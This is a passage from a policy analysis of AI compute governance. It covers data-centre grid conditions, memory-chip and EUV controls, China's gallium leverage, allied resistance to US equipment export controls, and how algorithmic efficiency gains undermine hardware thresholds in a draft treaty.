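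A permit or grid connection can be worth more to a data centre developer than a subsidy. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match the maximum power they request from the grid. A government could also make reporting a condition of approval, though developers might then choose another country.

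### Harm to phones and other products

CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* lists phones, laptops, game consoles and cars among the products the memory shortage already affects. Whether a government control would worsen these effects depends on which supply stage it targets.

Limiting HBM production would leave more memory for phones and other products that use ordinary DRAM. HBM takes about 22% of the world's DRAM wafers, so moving a tenth of those wafers back to ordinary DRAM would increase its supply by almost 3%. Limiting EUV machines would leave fewer chips for these products, because accelerator makers could outbid phone makers for the remaining supply. Phone buyers would feel the shortage first, and AI companies might not feel it until later. Governments could reserve some capacity for phones, but they would then need to monitor what each factory made.

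### Retaliation and dependence on allies

China also has leverage because it produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips (an HHI of 9,804). Akimitsu reports that China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters, but a complete loss of supply could stop production.

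Other countries could reduce this risk by recovering gallium from the alumina refineries they already run. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current gallium production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, so new producers would probably need guaranteed buyers.

Allies bear much of the cost of equipment controls. The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that China accounts for about a fifth of the company's sales this year, and that ASML argues a blockade would speed up China's work on its own machines. ASML has an interest in making this argument, but Huawei's response to the HBM controls makes it plausible.

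Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed Dutch opposition to the bill. After a meeting of trade ministers, the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites POLITICO. Germany is involved partly because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

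Japan has already weakened one set of controls. AI Frontiers reports that Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that gets 45% of its revenue from China. The United States then put the Chinese memory maker CXMT on a much narrower blacklist than it might have. Negotiating with allies first would produce firmer support but give Chinese buyers longer to stockpile.

Taiwan is hard to include in a treaty because most countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

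People who want governments to be more active also disagree about dependence on a few countries. Akimitsu treats concentrated supply as a vulnerability that industrial policy should reduce, while Barnett calls it an asset that governments should preserve. New TSMC fabs in Arizona and Japan partly satisfy both, because they spread production across countries without adding another company to monitor. A successful Chinese rival would not satisfy either of them. Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware controls may become unworkable if manufacturing spreads before governments adopt them.

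### Efficiency gains

Better algorithms weaken any limit on hardware, whichever supply stage governments control. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If the computing power of chips sold also grows 2.5-fold a year, the combined gain is 7.5-fold. Stopping the growth in chip sales would still leave the threefold gain from algorithms.

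Barnett cites other estimates as high as 60-fold a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, a threefold gain each year would mean that in about six years the same training would fit on 16 H100s, the number the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. At 60-fold a year, it would fit in about 19 months.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, a step Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Even without such restrictions, a limit on chips might slow efficiency gains somewhat, since researchers need computing power for experiments. Governments could also lower the 16-chip threshold, but if efficiency tripled each year, they would have to cut it to about five chips after one year and to fewer than two after the second. Production records could still show how many new chips existed, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups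 of them.
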